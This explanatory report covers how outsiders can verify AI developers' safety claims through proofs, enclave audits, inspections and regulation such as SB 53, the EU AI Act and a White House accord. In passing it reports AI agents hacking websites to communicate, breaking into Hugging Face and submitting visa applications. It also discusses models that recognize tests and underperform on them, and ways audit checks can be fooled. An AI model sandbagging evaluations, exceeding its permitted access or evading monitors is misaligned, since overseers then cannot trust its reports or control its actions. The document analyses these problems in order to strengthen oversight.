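Proving every answer is practical for a short test, but not for all the answers a company serves, because it takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally. The company could instead prove a random sample of one answer in 1,000, which would add about 7% to its computing. If it had secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it, as long as the company had to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the auditor would pick.

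Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

Users of a zero-knowledge proof still have to trust the software that checks it. FlashProve's makers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their protocol is sound, but they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. In March 2026, Google researchers announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) a way for a future quantum computer to break a common kind of encryption with far fewer computing resources. They withheld the method and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's checking code to "prove" an even better result that it did not have, as it described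 in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims.

### One claim in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses enclaves to test a model while keeping both the model and the test questions secret. Suppose a developer claims that its model scores below 0.221 on a virology test. That number is the experts' average score, which Anthropic used as a threshold for Mythos 5. The system would check the claim in these steps.

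1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the grading software.
2. The enclave starts up from software that anyone can inspect. The chip hashes that software and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. This signed statement is called an *attestation*.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
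4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single number, say 0.19.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties together the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. The statement goes into a public log.
6. When customers use the model later, another enclave loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log, and attaches a signed statement to each answer.

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. At those rates, a 150,000-token test would take about 23 hours instead of 12 minutes but still cost less than $10. The researchers expect enclaves on AI chips to reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

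Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that it had tried the method on one of its Gemini models. The evaluator could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this the first such test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. In a 2024 trial of OpenMined's software, Anthropic and the UK's AISI used only public material, including GPT-2.

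An enclave replaces trust in the developer with trust in whoever made the chip and manages its keys. In the Google pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud service, which is a drawback for an evaluator who doesn't want to rely on Google. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 specialists, reports that enclaves offer limited protection against skilled attackers with physical access to the hardware. It also reports that enclaves are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights can take up several terabytes.

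### What a signed score leaves open

If the enclave works, readers can trust that the developer did not invent the score of 0.19. The score can still be misleading, because on a test of 300 questions, a model that scores 0.19 could have a true success rate of about 0.23, which is over the threshold. The signature also does not show whether a multiple-choice test is a good measure of danger.

The enclave would still sign a low score if the developer had trained the model to fail, or if the model had recognized the test and underperformed. Secrecy makes this problem worse because auditors get a single number instead of the model's written reasoning. They could ask for the transcripts, but those would contain the dangerous information. A compromise is to agree in advance on several ways of prompting the model and have the enclave report the highest score.

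The last problem is that the tested model may differ from the one in use. Matching hashes show that two copies of the weights are identical, but Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, though part of the difference came from answers the software could not read. If scores above 55% had counted as dangerous, only the compressed model would have passed. Their system can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two are equally dangerous.

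A matching hash doesn't cover the product's tools and filters either, or any stronger model that never goes near the enclave.

### Supervised facilities

Skilled inspectors can adapt a test as they go, which an agreed program cannot do. In a supervised facility, they query the model on machines the developer controls, never receive a copy of the weights, and leave with only the notes that both sides have approved. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier labs, to work out how such access could be made secure.

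This method depends more on rules than on technology, so it mainly requires people's time. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, opened a center in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearance could examine its source code. Huawei paid for the center, and a board led by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, later oversaw it. The access allowed the staff to find serious flaws, but in 2018 the board reported that they still could not confirm that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks. AI inspectors would face the same difficulty, because they could not tell which weights a model was using by viewing it on a screen in a guarded room. They would also need an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof.

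### Taking a government's word for it

When evidence is too dangerous to show outsiders even in a secure room, they may have to rely on someone who has seen it. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

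The US and UK governments had already vouched for part of this. On December 2, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). One, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

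Whitehouse's statement is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, because the NCSC has the expertise to judge them and no product to sell. But the NCSC learned of the discovery from the NSA through classified channels, and the public doesn't know whether its mathematicians repeated the work or accepted the NSA's conclusion, so only one agency may have checked the claim. The NSA isn't neutral, since it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. In this case that makes its warning more believable, because a spy agency gives up a possible source of intelligence when it tells everyone to stop using cryptography that it might have been able to break.

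The confirmation provides much less information about how serious the weaknesses are. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026), neither the companies nor the US government has revealed whether the discoveries weaken some of the mathematical assumptions behind the cryptography or break it completely. Without that information, people online spread rumors that banks would soon be exposed, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

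Anthropic had published a separate result that week, a theoretical attack on two of the newer standards. Independent cryptographers could read that result and said the attack was not practical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Nobody outside a small circle can examine the secret weaknesses in the same way.

Whether the companies could have offered better evidence without revealing the method depends on what they found. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can check that it recovers keys. A company could let outsiders choose the keys, then return the solutions without disclosing its method. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is much harder to demonstrate.

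Any such demonstration would also reveal which algorithm is weak, which may be the most useful hint an attacker could get. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google's quantum method stayed secret for only a few days after the company published the zero-knowledge proof, which suggests that this worry is reasonable. The companies could at least have published a hash of their reports for outsiders to check later, but the joint statement does not include one.

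### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. The radiation from a warhead shows whether it is real, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of its design. An *information barrier* is a simple computer placed between the detector and the inspectors. It analyzes the measurement and shows only a green or red light for each agreed question, such as whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more than a set amount. An enclave that reports only whether a score is below a threshold works the same way.

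The warhead's owner fears that the box secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors fear that someone has rigged the light. Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, therefore began working together in 2007 on a box that both could understand. One way to build confidence is to make several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

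A green light shows that a container holds plutonium but doesn't establish that it holds a warhead. Inspectors could compare the object with a reference warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile, so that the owner could not prepare a fake. AI auditors could similarly take their reference hash from randomly chosen servers that are handling customers' requests, instead of from a model the developer hands over.

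The comparison between warheads and AI models fails in two ways. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, while plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. A company can also copy a model's weights in minutes, which a country can't do with a warhead.

Interest in AI agreements between countries has revived this kind of work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) surveyed ways for states to check one another's conduct, such as whether they evaluate powerful models before deploying them widely. An enclave would not be enough, because a government that controls the data center could tamper with the chips. Specialists at the AViD workshop therefore discussed adding sensors that measure a data center's power use from outside. The sensors give only a rough picture of what the computers are doing, so they are also less likely to leak secrets.

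Working hardware may not be enough to get an information barrier accepted. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency spent six years developing information barriers, and American scientists demonstrated one to a Russian delegation in 2000. The project ended in 2002 without any inspections, and no arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead.

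## What do governments require of AI developers, and should models need approval before release?

Proofs, enclaves and guarded rooms don't help if a developer refuses to use them, so it matters what governments require. As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union (EU) requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. California and the EU require developers to disclose how they manage the worst risks, and both can fine them for some false statements. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises, including one by six companies to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

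### Disclosure laws

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025, fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | The same | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What they disclose | Safety framework and model reports to the public, serious incidents and internal risks to the state | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Safety reports and serious incidents to the European Commission |
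| Who checks | Nobody routinely, but the attorney general can sue | A new state office, and the attorney general can sue | The Commission's AI Office, which can test models |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those above a revenue threshold must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines roughly as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can meet this requirement, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Companies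 may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published.

The final law doesn't require anyone to check what the company writes. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The state can seek a penalty for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The exemption is fair to engineers who make honest mistakes, but it would probably also protect an overconfident claim like the one Anthropic corrected after METR asked about the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning.

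A company can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework, according to a second California Legislature analysis. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also rewards vague promises, because it is harder to show that a company has broken them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

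Large developers must also send California confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days, but lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board for one another. OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks before the public did, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). Nobody seems to have been injured, so SB 53 may not have required a report. Aviation regulators, by contrast, also collect reports of near misses.

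New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Unlike California, New York will have an office within its Department of Financial Services that evaluates large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, and the department can write further rules.

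### The EU's power to test

The EU's AI Act goes further because it lets a regulator examine the model. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, protect it from theft, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents, appoint independent experts, and require access to the model and its source code. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

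Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. For a company with €50 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can impose it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information, even if the company was only negligent. This rule is much stricter than California's, but it doesn't cover what a company writes in a public system card.

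Most leading developers have signed the Act's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories normally send the AI Office a safety report by the time a model reaches the market. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies may often be able to use the second exception. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

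As of early December 2026, there seem to have been no public fines under SB 53 or the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission has had the power to fine developers under the Act's rules for only four months. California's first annual report on safety incidents isn't due until 2027 and will contain only combined, anonymous data. The toughest known action against a frontier model, the June recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, relied on US export controls instead of an AI safety law.

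### Washington's voluntary system

Federal testing before release began with individual agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first in August 2024 with the Commerce Department institute that later became CAISI, and several other leading developers have since made similar arrangements.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that added classified testing by national security agencies. Under the order, as described in WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the agencies use secret benchmarks to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and the government may choose "trusted partners" for early access as well. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive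 order* (2026). The order requires no license or test and gives the government no veto, so a developer can stay out of the program, or take part and still release a model that did badly.

In August, the leading companies agreed to a detailed framework for these reviews. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public does not know which models it covers or what the thresholds are. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but keeping the thresholds secret is harder to defend, because outsiders cannot tell what it means for a model to have gone through the review, and a small developer may not know whether the framework covers its next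 model.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The two-page accord asks for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
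2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

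A federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, held its first official meeting on October 15. It has 120 days, or until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But it is building a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

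The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force and the six companies agreed on these dates.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
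| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors will "monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord also does not define independence. Avani Desai, who heads Schellman, an auditing firm that sells AI assessments, criticized this omission in *Schellman CEO* (2026). She pointed out that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and that an auditor might judge controls it had helped design. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of their work. Schellman would benefit from rules that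 favor accredited firms, but her criticism is sound. The accord lets each company choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did when their auditors understated pollution.

The scope of the audits is just as uncertain. Under the accord, auditors assess whether the company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe, and the company writes those controls. An auditor could satisfy the accord by spending three weeks sending prompts to a public model or a year reading internal records.

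Auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the accord leaves open whether anyone outside the company will see their findings. A bad report would at least reach the directors, so they could not later claim that nobody had warned them.

### The argument for approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a process that would release powerful models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The June order contained no such requirement.

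Congress has considered tougher rules. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing program run by the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data or weights on request. Anyone who released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Developers would not have to pass the tests, so the bill is closer to compulsory inspection than to drug approval, although the department would also have to propose a permanent system of oversight.

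The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft from June 2026, includes provisions on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to Irwin. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

Supporters of approval can cite Volkswagen, which confessed only when regulators refused to approve its next models. A company that cannot sell its product until a regulator is satisfied has a strong reason to produce good evidence. It has much less reason to look hard for evidence of danger if the only threat is a $1 million fine and good-faith mistakes are exempt. Requiring approval also lets a regulator block a model when the evidence for its safety is poor, whereas a disclosure law lets the developer release it anyway.

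This argument is strongest for models with downloadable weights. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so any check has to happen before release.

The most careful study of requiring approval before release is *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's review deadlines. They define approval regulation as a government license that depends at least partly on experiments the company must run first. They warn that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly in four ways.

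- It is hard to define the product, because one model can power thousands of different applications.
- Regulators face *Knightian uncertainty*, which means they cannot put reliable probabilities on the possible harms.
- The risks can spread. A drug mostly endangers the people who take it, but a model can help one user harm millions of others.
- Responsibility is divided among the companies that train a model, adapt it and build products with it.

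Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They think governments could learn how to deal with some of these problems through lighter regulation and better tests.

### What would a model have to pass?

A drug company can show that patients who took its drug lived longer, but there is no agreed outcome to measure for a general-purpose model. If models recognize tests, good behavior during testing is weak evidence of how they will behave after release. Government approval might even make matters worse by leading customers to trust that weak evidence more.

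But drug regulators did not start with agreed methods either. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and the FDA did not set out in detail what counted as an adequate and well-controlled trial until 1970. The legal requirement gave companies a reason to run better trials.

An AI regulator could begin with claims that it can already test reasonably well. It could check that a company's filters are switched on for every group of users, hire skilled attackers to look for jailbreaks, and test how well the company protects its model weights from theft. It could also measure dangerous capabilities and demand stronger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. The approval should not cover claims that a model has no hidden goals, because a regulator who certified that today would be guessing.

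### Can approval keep up with the product?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. A regulator that reviewed every change would fall far behind, but if changes went unreviewed, companies could sell something quite different from what the regulator had approved, as Boeing did after it expanded MCAS.

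The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan for a frontier model might let the developer tighten a filter immediately, but require a new review before the developer loosened one, changed the weights or gave the model new tools. Small changes can still add up to a large one, so the plan would also need to specify when the next full review is due.

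### The price of delay

Delaying a release keeps the benefits of a better model from users and gives rivals time to catch up. If rivals need 6 to 12 months to catch up, as Anthropic expected in June, a 10-month review would use up most or all of a developer's lead, while a 30-day review would use 8% to 17% of it.

A short review also provides less assurance. METR's month-long review of Opus 4.6, for example, fell short of the second level on Brundage and colleagues' scale. A regulator could avoid some of this conflict by starting early. It could inspect a company's security, records and monitoring all year and test unfinished versions during training, leaving only the last checks for when the model was ready. It could also let vetted defenders use the model in the meantime, as the FDA lets some seriously ill patients take experimental drugs.

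Foreign competition is harder to deal with. A US approval law would not stop a Chinese company from putting a model's weights online, and holding back an American model achieves little if people can already download one that is at least as dangerous. This is a good reason to exempt models well behind the frontier, but it hardly applies to the most capable model in the world, which has no foreign equivalent yet.

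### Expertise and capture

An AI regulator would know less about a new model than its developer does, just as the FAA knew less about the 737 MAX than Boeing did, and it would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Still, the UK government has hired enough experts for AISI to find problems in unreleased models. Fees could pay for a larger agency. In fiscal year 2026, the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application that included clinical data. That is several times the estimated starting price of a second-level AI audit, and a leading AI company could easily afford it.

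But a regulator that depends on fees may favor the companies that pay them, and the FDA's handling of Aduhelm shows the risk of a regulator working too closely with a company it regulates. Large developers might also welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Congress could exempt small companies whose models are well below the frontier, but a small company with a dangerous model would still need to pay for a review.

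Political pressure is another danger. CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. But its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The article relies on unnamed sources and does not show that anyone changed a test result, but it shows how easily CAISI's reporting lines could change without a new law.

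China makes companies register most public chatbots with its internet regulator before launch, and the process includes tests for forbidden political content. Hundreds of AI services have gone through it, so reviewing models before release is practical. But the power to review chatbots also lets a government decide what its citizens can ask them.

A law could reduce these dangers by limiting the grounds for refusal to a short list of catastrophic risks. It could also let companies appeal to a court and require the regulator to publish its reasons for both approvals and refusals. The regulator could still make bad decisions, but outsiders would be able to see them. The June framework is a poor starting point because even its thresholds are secret.

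### Danger before release

Approval at release comes too late for some of the worst risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, and thieves could steal an unreleased model. A strict approval rule might also encourage companies to keep their strongest models for themselves, as Anthropic has done with Model 2. The EU's Act has a similar weakness because its duties mainly apply to models that companies put on the market.

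A regulator could deal with this by intervening earlier. It could require AI developers to get permission before a very large training run, much as drug companies do before their first human trial, and again before giving a new model to hundreds of employees or connecting it to the internet. Or it could license the company instead of the model, as nuclear regulators license the operator of a power plant, and regularly inspect its security and containment.

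Either approach would give the government power over private research, which is a much bigger step than vetting a product. The regulator would also have to find training runs that a company had not declared, and no auditor can reliably do that yet. California's confidential summaries of internal risks are a modest alternative. The state at least learns from them what a company believes about its internal models, although nobody has to check whether the company is right.

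### Licensed private auditors

Governments could instead license private firms to do the checking. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a version of this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results, such as a maximum failure rate for a safeguard. These private regulators would compete to design ways of achieving those results, and each developer would have to hire one and follow its rules. The government would monitor the private regulators and withdraw the licenses of those that performed badly.

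Private firms can offer higher salaries than a government agency and change their methods faster. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient firm. This kind of system has failed in Europe, where private companies called *notified bodies* certify many medical devices. One of them, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, certified the quality controls of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse while it was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, so the company could hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. EU law now requires unannounced visits.

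A regulator could also use the random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks from the Gujarat experiment, with government testers doing the back-checks. Random assignment would be cruder with only six companies in the accord and few qualified auditors than it was with hundreds of factories, but it would still prevent developers from choosing their own auditors.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens after an unfavorable audit. If a developer needs the auditor's certificate to release a model, the system is a form of approval, with the same difficulties over endpoints and delay. If the auditor can only report, the developer may release the model anyway, but customers, insurers and prosecutors can compare its claims with the auditor's independent findings.

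Compulsory reporting is the better first step, because today's tests can expose many false claims but can't show that a model is safe. Congress could build on the accord by making audits mandatory, guaranteeing auditors access to internal models and records, and requiring them to publish a summary. It could also let a regulator block a release in a few clear cases, such as when independent testers repeatedly break the safeguards on a model that can help make biological weapons.
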